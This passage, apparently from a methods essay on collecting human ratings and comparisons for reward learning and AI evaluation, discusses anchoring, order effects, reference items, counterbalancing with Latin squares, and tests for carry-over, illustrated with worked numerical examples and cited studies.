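where s1 and s2 are the weights on the first and second items. If the weights are equal, r cancels and the result is s(u1 − u2). If they differ, r stays in. Suppose s1 is 0.6, s2 is 0.9, and both items are worth 7. After a run of mediocre items, with r at 5, the difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.6, so the second item seems better. After a run of excellent items, with r at 9, it is +0.6, and the first item seems better. The items are equally good, and what the person saw before the pair decides which one wins.

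Evidence suggests that the weights differ. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people compare a fixed standard with an item that varies. People's sensitivity to the difference depends on whether the standard comes first or second, which models that simply subtract one impression from the other can't easily explain. Unequal weights can explain it, because a change in the varying item then counts for more in one position than in the other.

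These experiments used vibrations and durations, which a person can't go back to. Someone comparing two short texts side by side can reread the first, so the effect is probably smaller there. It could matter more for videos, speech and long documents.

The weight a rater gives each criterion can also carry over from earlier pairs. Suppose a rater weights accuracy and friendliness equally. Answer A is 2 points more accurate than B, and B is 3 points friendlier, so A's overall score minus B's is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and she prefers B. Then she judges a pair in which one answer contains an embarrassing factual error. If that leads her to raise the weight on accuracy to 0.7, the difference between A and B becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, and she prefers A. The reversal comes from the change in her weights rather than from how she uses a rating scale, so asking for comparisons instead of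 ratings doesn't prevent it.

### Ratings beside a reference

Displaying a reference answer could make a rater's standards drift less, because she would in effect be comparing every answer with the same item. But the reference can also act as an anchor.

In the chatbot experiment from *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, 77 crowd workers each judged 50 sets of replies, using any number they liked. Some workers saw a standard reply with a score of 100, and others saw none. The questions about readability and coherence appeared on one screen for some workers and on separate screens for others, which made four groups of 18 to 22 people.

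The standard raised the average rating from 58.9 to 72.9 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61.3 to 69.0 when they were on separate screens. With both questions on one screen, readability ratings rose by about 18 points and coherence ratings by about 10, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Subtracting a single constant from all the ratings would therefore not have removed the standard's effect.

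The standard also affected how much the workers agreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated.

| | Readability, no standard | Readability, with standard | Coherence, no standard | Coherence, with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
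| One question per screen | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Agreement rose in three of the four cases and fell slightly in the other. The workers saw the number and the standard reply together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the improvement may be legitimate. When people can use any number, a shared standard lets them know what 100 means, and a sample reply gives them an idea of what "coherent" should cover.

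Still, agreement between raters is weak evidence that their ratings are accurate. Suppose the right scores for three replies are 40, 60 and 80. Without a reference, one rater gives 30, 60 and 90, and another gives 50, 60 and 70. They disagree about two of the replies, but their average scores are exactly right. With a reference at 100, both give 70, 80 and 90. They now agree perfectly, but every score is too high, and the gap between the best and worst replies is half what it should be. Strong disagreement does show that individual ratings are unreliable, at least if there is one right score for everyone. But raters who agree strongly may be responding to the quality in question or just to the reference score they were all shown.

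### Showing people their previous answer

A fixed reference pulls every rating toward one point, while a person's previous answer changes each time, so showing it could introduce order effects. In Li's workload study, which used a standard questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, showing people their previous answers made rating easier but seemed to slightly reduce the difference between ratings of the easy and hard memory tasks.

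A mild pull toward the previous answer would shrink that difference and leave the overall workload almost unchanged, as Li found. Suppose people would normally rate the easy task 2 and the hard one 5, and the second rating moves a tenth of the way toward the first. Those who start with the easy task rate it 2 and the hard one 4.7, and those who start with the hard task rate it 5 and the easy one 2.3. If half the people start with each, the average is 2.15 for the easy task and 4.85 for the hard one. The gap shrinks from 3 to 2.7, but the overall average is still 3.5.

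Another study supports showing people their previous answer. In *For better or for worse?* (2023), 178 people rated their emotions repeatedly in daily life. According to m-Path, the survey platform used, the format changed every four days. People used a plain slider from 0 to 100, the same slider with a mark labelled "Last" at their previous rating, or a scale from −50 to +50 for how much the emotion had changed. Participants found the marked slider the easiest and most accurate to use, and it produced less measurement error than the plain one. The researchers advised against using the change scale.

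Lower measurement error doesn't prove that ratings are more accurate, for the same reason that agreement between raters doesn't. A person who stays close to her last mark will produce a smoother series even if her feelings were less steady. But in a few cases, ratings made with the last mark visible were also more closely related to outside measures such as neuroticism, and smoothness alone wouldn't explain that. The two studies also had different aims. A shrunken gap between ratings matters more when comparing two products or chatbot answers than when tracking one person's mood, where the aim is to keep each rating on the same scale as the last.

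### The case for ratings

The strongest argument for ratings is that they can convey information that a comparison can't. If a robot's two attempts at walking are both terrible, a person comparing them can pick the less terrible one, but she can't say that neither is any good or how much better the winner is. White, Wu and colleagues make this case in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and propose a method that learns from ratings of single video clips.

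Their reward model predicts a total reward for each clip and sorts the clips into classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good". It sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many clips as the person put in it. Training then adjusts the predicted rewards until clips tend to fall in the class the person chose.

White and colleagues tested the method with 20 people, who taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of them, in random order. The robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding and more discouraging. However, they showed no overall preference for either method.

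People gave more answers per minute when rating, but they got through more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute against 14, because each comparison involves two clips. They were also more comfortable rating. The ratings in this study had only two levels, so each carried at most one bit, the same as a comparison, and the study with volunteers didn't test whether finer ratings help. In a separate test, one of the researchers tried between two and eight levels, and the robot learned better with three to seven than with two or eight.

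Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a successor called R4, which needs no boundaries between classes. It takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their predicted rewards, and penalises the reward model by the mean squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. The penalty is zero when the model's order matches the person's. If a person put three clips in classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives them ranks 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

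In simulations on six robot tasks, R4 learned faster than every rival method in three tasks and reached higher final scores in four. The rivals included three that learn from comparisons. All the methods learned from the same number of answers, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips for the comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate clips, and R4 again did better than the earlier rating method. The participants chose to use between 4 and 12 classes and reported a low workload of about 2 out of 7.

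R4 uses only the order of the ratings, but this doesn't cancel drift the way a comparison does, because the person judges the clips at different times. Early in training, when the robot keeps falling over, she may call a few wobbly steps "good". Later, when it can walk, she may call a better clip "ok". R4's training will then push the reward for the wobbly steps above the reward for the better clip. R4's mathematical guarantees hold only if each rating class matches a fixed range of rewards, without errors, so they don't cover this case.

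Kharyal and colleagues know that people's standards change, so R4 lets the classes change during training. Fine distinctions among early failures can later merge into a single low class. But the simulated ratings came from the task's true reward, and the eight volunteers rated a fixed set of clips, not an improving robot. Neither test shows how well the method works when a real person becomes stricter as the robot gets better. White and colleagues also list inconsistent ratings over time, from tiredness or wandering attention, as an open problem.

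### The case for comparisons

Comparisons tend to have less random error per answer than ratings. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found this in a variety of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Comparisons were also typically faster in those tasks, the opposite of what White and colleagues found. Which is faster probably depends largely on how long it takes to look at an item. When every clip has to play, a second one adds time, but when people can see two items at a glance, picking one may be quicker than deciding on a number.

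Comparisons can have less error than ratings, but each one gives less information. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the better choice depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are, not on how many items or answers there are. Comparisons are better when their noise is far enough below that of ratings, and ratings are better when the gap is too small, but the theory can't yet decide for a range in between. This analysis treats all error as random. Drift in raters' standards adds error to ratings but not to comparisons, so where standards drift, comparisons should be the better choice more often than a measurement of random noise alone would suggest.

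In the best direct test, the same people both rated and compared the same items. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared paintings in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (which is 1 when all the rankings are identical), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

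The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers used equal numbers of each. A stronger objection is that experts can agree without being accurate. Zhao and colleagues partly address this using paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low quality through discussion. Rankings from comparisons put one painting from each group in the right order 92% of the time, against 86% for ratings. This is closer to a test of accuracy, although the "right" order also came from experts.

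The researchers couldn't tell from comparisons alone whether a painting deserved a 2 or a 4, or how a landscape compared with a portrait. So they used the comparisons to order the paintings and set the scale using a small set of paintings whose ratings the experts had closely agreed on. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores then gave nearly the same results, differing by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the rated paintings.

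A developer who can collect both seems best off using comparisons to find out which items are better, since drift would do the most harm there, and a few careful ratings to find out whether any of them are good. If the rated items are meant to hold the scale steady, raters should see them throughout the session, not only at the start. If only one kind of question is possible, comparisons are safer for long sessions in which quality changes a lot, and ratings are more attractive when items take a long time to view or may all be bad.

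### Reading an answer or hearing it

People have to hear spoken answers one after the other, whereas they can see texts side by side. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, studied how this affects people's preferences. They made spoken versions of the two possible replies in each of 100 chatbot conversations. Of the 94 people whose answers they kept, some read the replies and others heard them. Both groups rated the replies one at a time on a slider from 1 to 100, which hid the number so that it wouldn't act as an anchor. About nine people rated each reply in each form.

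The reply that came second got higher ratings, by an estimated 2.6 points. The effect was about the same for text and speech, so it seems to come from seeing or hearing replies in sequence rather than from sound itself. Ratings did not drift over the 20 pairs each person judged. This is evidence against a general drift in ratings during a session of about that length, although some people could have become stricter while others became more lenient.

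Broukhim and colleagues recommend ratings over bare choices for this reason. If the second reply leads by 20 points, an analyst can subtract the 2.6-point bias and see that the reply still leads. If she knows only that the person chose the second reply, she has no score to correct. She can still estimate the average bias from many choices if she knows which reply came first each time, but she can't tell which individual choices it changed.

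Listeners and readers preferred the same reply in only 53 of the 100 conversations, hardly more than chance. Some of this disagreement must be noise. The average of nine ratings was fairly reliable (0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text), but those figures describe how well the ratings separate all 200 replies, and two replies to the same message are harder to separate. Noise doesn't seem to explain all of it, though. The groups preferred different replies in 68% of the conversations that made sense only in light of an earlier message, compared with 35% of those that stood on their own. Listeners also wrote more about whether a reply would help the user, and readers more about detail. People may judge a reply by different criteria when they hear it, in which case developers can't simply reuse preferences about text to train a system that speaks.

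### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Developers usually choose a formula for how people make choices and hope that people follow it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people answered so that their choices would fit the formula.

Participants in one study compared short clips of a van in a simple game. The van lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one van picks up a coin while driving away from the goal, and a second drives straight toward the goal but doesn't reach it before the clip ends. The first van has more points so far, but the second has made better decisions. Most developers assume that people choose by the points collected within the clip, which researchers call partial return. An alternative formula uses regret,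 which measures how far the van's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A system that assumes the wrong formula will infer the wrong preferences.

The researchers tried three ways of getting people to judge by one formula or the other. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, taught people to work it out themselves, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to count points, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to think about regret.

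| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices fitted partial return better | Choices fitted regret better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the figures isn't practical outside an experiment, because a developer who knew them wouldn't need to ask anyone. Training is practical, but the researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating.

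A better fit did not always lead to a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the true rewards, so they could check whether a system trained on people's choices learned to play well. It usually did better than a system trained on choices the researchers had not tried to influence. But when people learned to count points, their choices fitted the formula better and the system often did worse. When people learned regret and then switched games, their choices fitted no better, yet the system did better. Both exceptions are uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers judged these results from graphs. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true rewards, so a developer might see only the improved fit.

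The experiments didn't test order effects. A question that names a criterion might reduce one of them, since a rater who has to judge "decision-making" every time is less free to carry over a different standard from the last pair. But wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where the van would end up as well as the points it had collected. Instead, people's choices moved significantly closer to regret.

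## Ordering the items, and when counterbalancing fails

Whether a developer asks for ratings or comparisons, she has to decide which items each person judges and in what order. A between-subjects design avoids carry-over between items by having each person judge only one, so nobody who rates B has seen A. But some people give higher ratings than others, and an item can score well because it happened to get generous raters. In a within-subjects design, each person judges every item, so a generous rater raises all the scores alike and her generosity doesn't affect the differences between items. The disadvantage is that every rating after a person's first can be affected by the items she has already seen.

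### What each ordering removes

Counterbalancing two items takes only two orders, but four items have 24 possible orders and six have 720. Researchers who can't use them all often use a Latin square, a table in which each row is one order and each item appears once in every row and once in every column. The simplest one for four items has the rows ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each item takes each position once, so anything that depends only on position, such as tiredness, affects all four equally. But B comes straight after A in three of the four rows, and A never comes straight after B.

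In a balanced Latin square, each item also comes straight after every other item equally often. The statistician E. J. Williams published a way to construct such designs in 1949. *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, a guide to experiments in human–computer interaction, gives a method for an even number of items. The first row is A, B, the last letter, C, the second-to-last letter, D and so on. Each column then continues down alphabetically, returning to A after the last letter. For four items, this gives ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. No single square works for three or five items, so researchers use two, the second of which reverses every row of the first.

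Suppose the four items are really worth 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and each rating after the first moves a fifth of the way toward the value of the item just before it. If equal numbers of people follow each row, the average ratings are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying value | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Average rating, simple Latin square | 29 | 37 | 57 | 77 |
| Average rating, balanced Latin square | 26 | 42 | 58 | 74 |

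With the simple square, the gap between A and B shrinks from 20 points to 8, while the other two gaps between neighbouring items stay at 20. With the balanced square, all three gaps shrink to 16. The balanced square spreads the pull evenly without removing it, so each item's average moves a fifth of the way toward the average of all four. The ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps are correct, which is enough to identify the best item, but the results underestimate how much better it is.

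Over many raters, a fresh random order for each one gives the same averages as the balanced square, because each item is equally likely to follow any other. With only a few raters, chance can leave some pairs unbalanced, so a balanced square is safer. A square is impractical for thousands of items, so random orders are the obvious choice there.

Giving each rater a fresh order also keeps the sequence from pushing all the raters the same way on the same item. People who answer yes or no to a series of items may expect the answers to alternate, and researchers have found signs of this in the decisions of loan officers and asylum judges. If everyone sees the same order, a run of items that deserve a yes pushes all the raters toward no on the next item.

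Recent studies of generative AI differ in how much they randomize. In *Tuning-free Visual Effect Transfer across Videos* (2026), raters chose between two edited videos. Each of the 30 raters in an experiment saw the pairs in a new random order, and the two videos in each pair were randomly placed on the left or right. The user study in *Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* (2026) had 12 questions, each comparing the new method's output with a rival's. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the questionnaire, each with its own question order and its own random choice of sides.

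With only four editions, each question can come directly after at most four of the other eleven, and the sides can end up unbalanced by chance. If the researchers drew the sides independently, the chance that the new method appeared on the same side for a given question in all four editions was 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8. We would expect that to happen for one or two of the 12 questions. Adding a copy of each edition with the sides swapped would balance them. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because they would get the same four editions.

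### Why averaging over both orders can fail

Suppose half the people judge A and then B, and the other half judge B and then A. Let LA be the carry-over from A to B, meaning the number of points that B gains from coming after A, and let LB be the carry-over from B to A. Either can be negative. Leaving out random error, the ratings are:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | uA | uB + LA |
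| B first | uA + LB | uB |
| Average of the two orders | uA + LB/2 | uB + LA/2 |

Subtracting one average from the other gives

measured difference = (uA − uB) + (LB − LA)/2

If coming second adds 5 points to either item, LA and LB are both 5, the last term is zero, and counterbalancing works. If LA and LB differ, half the difference stays in the result, however many people take part.

The size of the error is easiest to see on a 100-point scale:

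| Carry-over | A first | B first | True gap, A − B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-point pull toward the first item | A 60, B 54 | B 50, A 56 | 10 | 6 |
| 4-point push away from the first item | A 60, B 46 | B 50, A 64 | 10 | 14 |
| A adds 8 points to B, B adds nothing to A | A 60, B 65 | B 57, A 60 | 3 | −1 |

In the first row, the pull is equally strong in both directions, but the carry-over doesn't cancel, because A pulls B up (LA = 4) and B pulls A down (LB = −4). The error is (−4 − 4)/2, or −4 points. Ordinary anchoring therefore makes LA and LB unequal whenever the items differ in value, so asymmetric transfer doesn't require a special relationship between A and B. Contrast also makes them unequal, but in the opposite direction, which exaggerates the gap between the items.

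In the last row, a researcher would conclude that B is better, even though A is. A simple pull toward the first item can't cause this reversal, because it moves B's rating closer to A's value without going past it. Here, B's rating goes from 57 to 65, past A's 60. This might happen if using A taught people a skill that made B feel easier, while using B taught them nothing that helped with A.

A common check for order effects compares all the first ratings with all the second ones. The second ratings are higher by (LA + LB)/2 on average, but this difference doesn't measure the error in the measured gap. In the first two rows of the table, LA and LB add up to zero, so the check shows no order effect even though the measured gap is wrong by 4 points.

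*ParallelPilot* (2026) provides an example of the check, in a study of a tool for people who supervise several AI coding agents at once. Sixteen people took part in two sessions, and the researchers compared five sets of ratings from the first session with those from the second. Average workload fell from 3.60 to 3.27, for example, and ratings for control and verification rose from 3.90 to 4.17. None of the five differences was significant, and the paper notes that such a small sample doesn't rule out carry-over. With 16 people, an average change has to be a little over half a standard deviation to be significant. A larger sample would detect smaller changes, but still only in the sum of LA and LB, and counterbalancing fails because of their difference. (Looking for that difference requires comparing the people who had one order with those who had the other.)

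Counterbalancing can work even when the results differ greatly between the two orders. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), people operated a simulated drone system once with decision support based on eye tracking and once without it. They performed better with the support overall (p = 0.013), but the benefit appeared only among people who did the trial without support first (p < 0.001). Those who started with the support did about equally well in both trials (p = 0.770).

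Practice could explain this. Suppose the support adds 10 points, and practice adds 10 points to whichever trial comes second. People who start without the support improve by 20 points, while people who start with it stay level because they lose the support but gain the practice. The average benefit is 10 points, which is correct. Suppose instead that practice has no effect, but people who start with the support keep the habits they learned from it after it is removed. They again stay level, while the others improve by 10 points, so the average benefit is 5 points, half the true figure. Both explanations predict a benefit in only one order, but counterbalancing gives the wrong answer only when the habits carry over. The study measured performance, but the same reasoning applies to ratings.

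### From heat and noise to ratings

Psychologists first worked on this problem in studies of performance. In 1966, E. C. Poulton and P. R. Freeman warned that asymmetric transfer could still occur in balanced designs. In 1979, Poulton and R. S. Edwards compared three similar within-subjects experiments on the effects of mild heat. One combined the heat with low-frequency noise, one with a small dose of the sedating drug hyoscine, and one with the loss of a night's sleep.

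Poulton and Edwards found that people's performance in the control condition could depend on which second stress the experiment included. This is a serious problem because researchers measure every other condition against the control. Suppose people would normally score 50 in the control condition and 52 in the heat, but transfer from the other conditions raises the control score to 55. Heat then appears to lower performance by 3 points when it actually raises it by 2. They reported that bias in the control condition could create an apparently reliable effect or turn a positive effect into a negative one, and that the direction of transfer could change with the order of the conditions. They advised measuring the transfer bias in every within-subjects experiment by running separate groups as well.

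Cockburn and Gutwin (2019) studied asymmetric transfer in subjective ratings. Their title links it to anchoring, and the two-order formula gives a reason for that link. *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* (Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin, 2017) had earlier examined order within a single interaction and found that recent events affected people's preferences.

### First ratings and separate groups

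A researcher who has counterbalanced two items already has the separate groups that Poulton and Edwards recommended. She can discard each person's second rating and compare A's ratings from one group with B's from the other. Neither LA nor LB affects those first ratings, so the estimate has no carry-over. It is less precise, though, because she loses half the ratings and can no longer cancel out each person's generosity.

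The loss depends on how similar a person's two ratings tend to be. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's ratings of one item, r the correlation between each person's ratings of A and B, and n the number of people. The variance of the estimated difference is then

using both ratings: 2σ²(1 − r)/n

using first ratings only: 4σ²/n

If r is 0.5, using only first ratings makes the variance four times as large, so the researcher would need four times as many people for the same precision. If r is 0.8, she would need ten times as many.

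Whether this is worth it depends on the size of the study. The next table assumes σ is 20 points and r is 0.5. The standard error is the typical random error in the estimated difference. The last column gives the carry-over bias, (LB − LA)/2, above which first ratings have the smaller expected squared error.

| People | Standard error, both ratings | Standard error, first ratings only | Bias above which first ratings are better |
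|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 4-point bias from ordinary anchoring in the earlier example would be worth accepting in a laboratory study with 40 people, where discarding all but the first ratings would do more harm, but not in one with 400. Keeping only first ratings discards a larger share of the data when people judge more items, since someone who rates ten answers provides only one first rating.

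First ratings have another weakness, which collecting them from more people can't fix. A person who sees only one item has to choose what to compare it with, and people who see different items may choose different comparisons. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to judge how large the number 9 is and a separate group to judge 221. The average rating was higher for 9. Presumably, 9 seemed large among single digits and 221 seemed small among three-digit numbers.

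Something similar happened in research on probability. In a 1973 study, Kahneman and Tversky gave different groups different base rates (how common something is in the population). This made no difference to their judgements, so people seemed to ignore base rates. In 1983, Birnbaum and Barbara Mellers had each person judge cases with several base rates, and the base rates had large effects. Seeing the range may have shown people that the information mattered, or it may have suggested that the researchers expected them to use it.

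A similar insensitivity may have affected a workload experiment with 98 people in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025). Participants typed with a single key, pressing the space bar when a moving highlight reached the group of letters they wanted. The highlight moved every second for some participants and every half second for others. The faster version was clearly harder, requiring an average of 11.8 highlight steps per character instead of 5.6. Yet participants who used it rated its workload at 48 out of 100, while those who used the slower version rated theirs at 52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

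Babaei and colleagues point out that each person saw only one level of difficulty, so nobody had a reference task. They also consider other explanations, including too few participants and a questionnaire that isn't sensitive enough for this kind of task. We can't tell from the result which explanation is right, but it fits Li's observation, drawn from earlier work, that people find it difficult to answer such questionnaires in absolute terms.

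Using separate groups doesn't remove context either, because people adapt to the condition they are given. In some reaction-time experiments, a warning comes a few seconds before the signal to respond. People's readiness depends on the mix of delays they have experienced if the delay varies, but if each person always gets the same delay, they learn to be ready when it ends. Neither design measures how fast people react when they have no expectations.

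The right context for a rating depends on where the results will apply, so first ratings are most useful for items that people will also see in isolation.

### Practice items

Another approach is to show people the range of quality before their ratings count. In the earlier range–frequency example, a rater who had seen items worth 10, 20 and 30 gave an item worth 50 a 7, but only a 4.75 if she had also seen an item worth 90. If she begins with two practice items, worth 10 and 90, and compares later items with those as well, she rates the 50 at 4.9 before seeing the other 90 and 4.5 after. This reduces the order effect from 2.25 points to 0.4.

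Some evidence suggests that order effects are strongest early on. In *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair ran five studies in which 726 people judged how clearly two groups of points were separated in a scatterplot. People judged the same plot differently depending on which plots they had seen before, and the anchoring appeared when they made few repeated judgements. If a rater's standard settles as she sees more examples, a few practice items should help it settle before the real ratings begin.

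The order of the practice items may also matter. When Bahník and colleagues gave people two anchors in opposite directions, the second seemed to have more influence on what followed. If everyone practises on a bad item and then an excellent one, the excellent item may affect everybody's first real rating in the same way. Shuffling the practice items for each rater avoids this.

The raters in *Tuning-free Visual Effect Transfer across Videos* had five practice trials with immediate feedback before they started. This is a sensible way to make sure that people understand the question, but it also teaches them which answers the researchers consider right. That may be what the researchers want when they ask whether a video preserves the original scene, but if they ask which answer people like, feedback could replace the raters' preferences with the researchers' own.

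Practice items also have to cover the range that raters will see later. This is easy with a fixed set of chairs or paintings, but harder with a system that is still learning, because its best behaviour doesn't exist yet when the first raters practise.

### Reference items that distort

Adding items to stabilize how people use a rating scale can shift their ratings instead. *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards* (Brewer and Chapman, 2003) describes a study by Marsh and Parducci in which people rated the same 27 target items alongside extra items. The targets got higher ratings when the extra items were low than when they were high, which is the contrast effect that range–frequency theory predicts. If every rater sees the same extra items, researchers can still compare the targets with each other, but they can't safely compare the ratings with those from a study that used different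 extra items, even if the scale and instructions were identical.

Audio quality researchers routinely use such items. In a common listening test called MUSHRA, people rate several versions of the same recording on one screen. The set includes an unlabelled copy of the original and some deliberately degraded versions, which the researchers call anchors. The original and the anchors give listeners examples of very good and very bad sound, and should make ratings from different sessions easier to compare.

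That works only if listeners rate the anchors the same way they rate everything else. In ODAQ, an open dataset of audio-quality ratings, listeners rated the anchors differently when they were told about them. A listener who knows that a version is there to mark the bottom of the scale may rate it low for that reason, rather than for how it sounds. If some groups know about the anchors and others don't, using the anchors' scores to align the groups' scales would introduce an error into all the other ratings. At the least, researchers should give everyone the same instructions and report what they were.

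Another way to use reference items is to put the same one before each item that matters. The worked exercises in *evaluation techniques*, for students of human–computer interaction, discuss an experiment in which people learn two sets of icons, A and N, and each set may interfere with the other. One proposal is to add a third set of random icons, R, and use the orders RARN and RNRA. Both A and N then come straight after R, which is meant to swamp any transfer between them. Another proposal is to have people alternate between A and N during training, but this could have the same flaw as the original experiment, because nobody would learn either set on its own.

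The R items should prevent the kind of reversal in which A adds 8 points to B, as long as the effect of A fades while people work on R. They don't help with ordinary anchoring. Suppose each rating moves a fraction k of the way toward the value of the previous item. When R comes before both A and B, the measured gap is

[uA + k(r − uA)] − [uB + k(r − uB)] = (1 − k)(uA − uB)

where r now stands for the value of R. Counterbalancing A and B without R gives exactly the same gap. With a true gap of 10 points and k = 0.4, both designs give 6. The reference items double the length of the session and leave the error where it was. Their main benefit is that the error no longer depends on anything peculiar to the pair A and B.

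### Breaks

A break lets physical effects wear off, such as tired ears or traces of a drug, and it may restore a rater's attention. It does much less to reduce the influence of what she remembers, so a five-minute pause is unlikely to remove an anchor's effect. In Bahník's experiment with random sizes, anchors still affected people's estimates after twelve other questions, and researchers have detected the influence of random prices weeks later.

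The experiment with the single-key keyboard offers slightly more encouraging evidence about unrelated tasks. Before typing, each person did an easy memory task in one round and a hard one in the other. To test whether the difficulty of the memory task would affect the workload ratings for typing, the researchers told people to rate only the typing. The average ratings were 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one, not a detectable difference (p = 0.49). A second workload questionnaire gave the same result.

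This is weak evidence that carry-over is absent, because the same questionnaires also failed to detect the difference between the fast and slow keyboards. Some people may also have repeated their earlier answers, since they rated the same typing task in both rounds. They never rated the memory task, so they had no rating from it to act as an anchor. When people rate one chatbot answer after another, each rating can act as an anchor for the next, even if there is a break between them.

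For a large collection of ratings, it is probably best to give each rater a few shuffled practice items that cover the expected range, then the real items in a fresh random order. Enough raters should start with each important item that their first ratings alone give a usable estimate. With only a few dozen raters and a few items, a balanced Latin square is better than random orders, and the researcher will usually have to keep all the ratings and accept some bias. In both cases, she should store the full order each rater saw, because doing so takes almost no effort at the time and the order is often impossible to reconstruct later.

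## Testing collected ratings for order effects

A researcher who has stored the order in which each rater saw the items can check whether that order changed the ratings. The simplest check compares an item's ratings when it came first with its ratings when it came later. Other checks need two groups who saw the items in opposite orders, long runs of ratings from each person, or people who rated the same item more than once.

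### The same item, first and later

If each rater saw the items in a separately randomized order, the people who rated an item first are a random sample of all the raters. A reliable difference between their average rating of that item and everyone else's must come from the item's position or from what people saw before it.

It is best to do this item by item, because opposite shifts can cancel in an average over all the items, as they did in the earlier two-order example. The researcher should also split the later ratings by the item rated just before, since a strong item and a weak one may push them in opposite directions.

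Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) ran a clean version of this comparison in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*. They took 400 queries from the Bing search engine and had 220 paid assessors label web pages as Bad, Good or Perfect answers to them. One group of 81 assessors judged a single target page for each query. Two other groups judged another page for the same query first, then the target page. Three people in each group judged each page, and the majority decided its label.

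Assessors who had just labelled a page Good were more likely than the first group to label the target Good, and those who had just chosen Perfect were more likely to choose Perfect again. But those who had just chosen Bad were less likely to choose it again. The chi-squared statistic, which grows with the difference between two sets of labels, was 80.5 after a Good page, 8.9 after a Bad one and 6.8 after a Perfect one. The paper's p-values for the last two, 0.003 and 0.009, fit a test with one degree of freedom. Comparing three labels between two groups requires two degrees of freedom, which gives p-values of 0.012 and 0.034, so the evidence for those two effects is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest.

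The first group also had some context, because its members each judged about 15 pages, though for different queries. The experiment therefore measures the influence of the previous page for the same query, not of earlier judgements in general. An earlier study by Scholer and colleagues examined a longer span of judgements and found a contrast effect, in which assessors who began with many highly relevant documents gave lower labels later. The two results are compatible if assessors give labels closer to their previous one but also become stricter after seeing many good documents.

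Shokouhi and colleagues also looked for anchoring in six weeks of Bing's search logs, using time spent on a page as a sign of its relevance. People who left the first result within 15 seconds also left the second within 15 seconds 46% more often than chance would predict. This could happen without anchoring, because poor results tend to appear together and some people skim everything. To address the first explanation, the researchers compared the same page for the same query when people opened it first and when they opened it later, and a difference remained. People who skim everything could still account for that difference, because the researchers had not assigned the order in which people opened the pages.

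### Comparing totals in a two-order study

When half the people rate A first and half rate B first, the researcher can add up each group's two averages. In the earlier example of a 4-point pull toward the first item, the people who started with A gave A 60 and B 54, a total of 114. Those who started with B gave B 50 and A 56, a total of 106. If the groups are equally generous, both totals contain uA + uB, which cancels:

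difference in totals = (uA + uB + LA) − (uA + uB + LB) = LA − LB

The carry-over is therefore unequal by 8 points. This lowers the measured gap by half that amount, 4 points, so it is 6 instead of 10.

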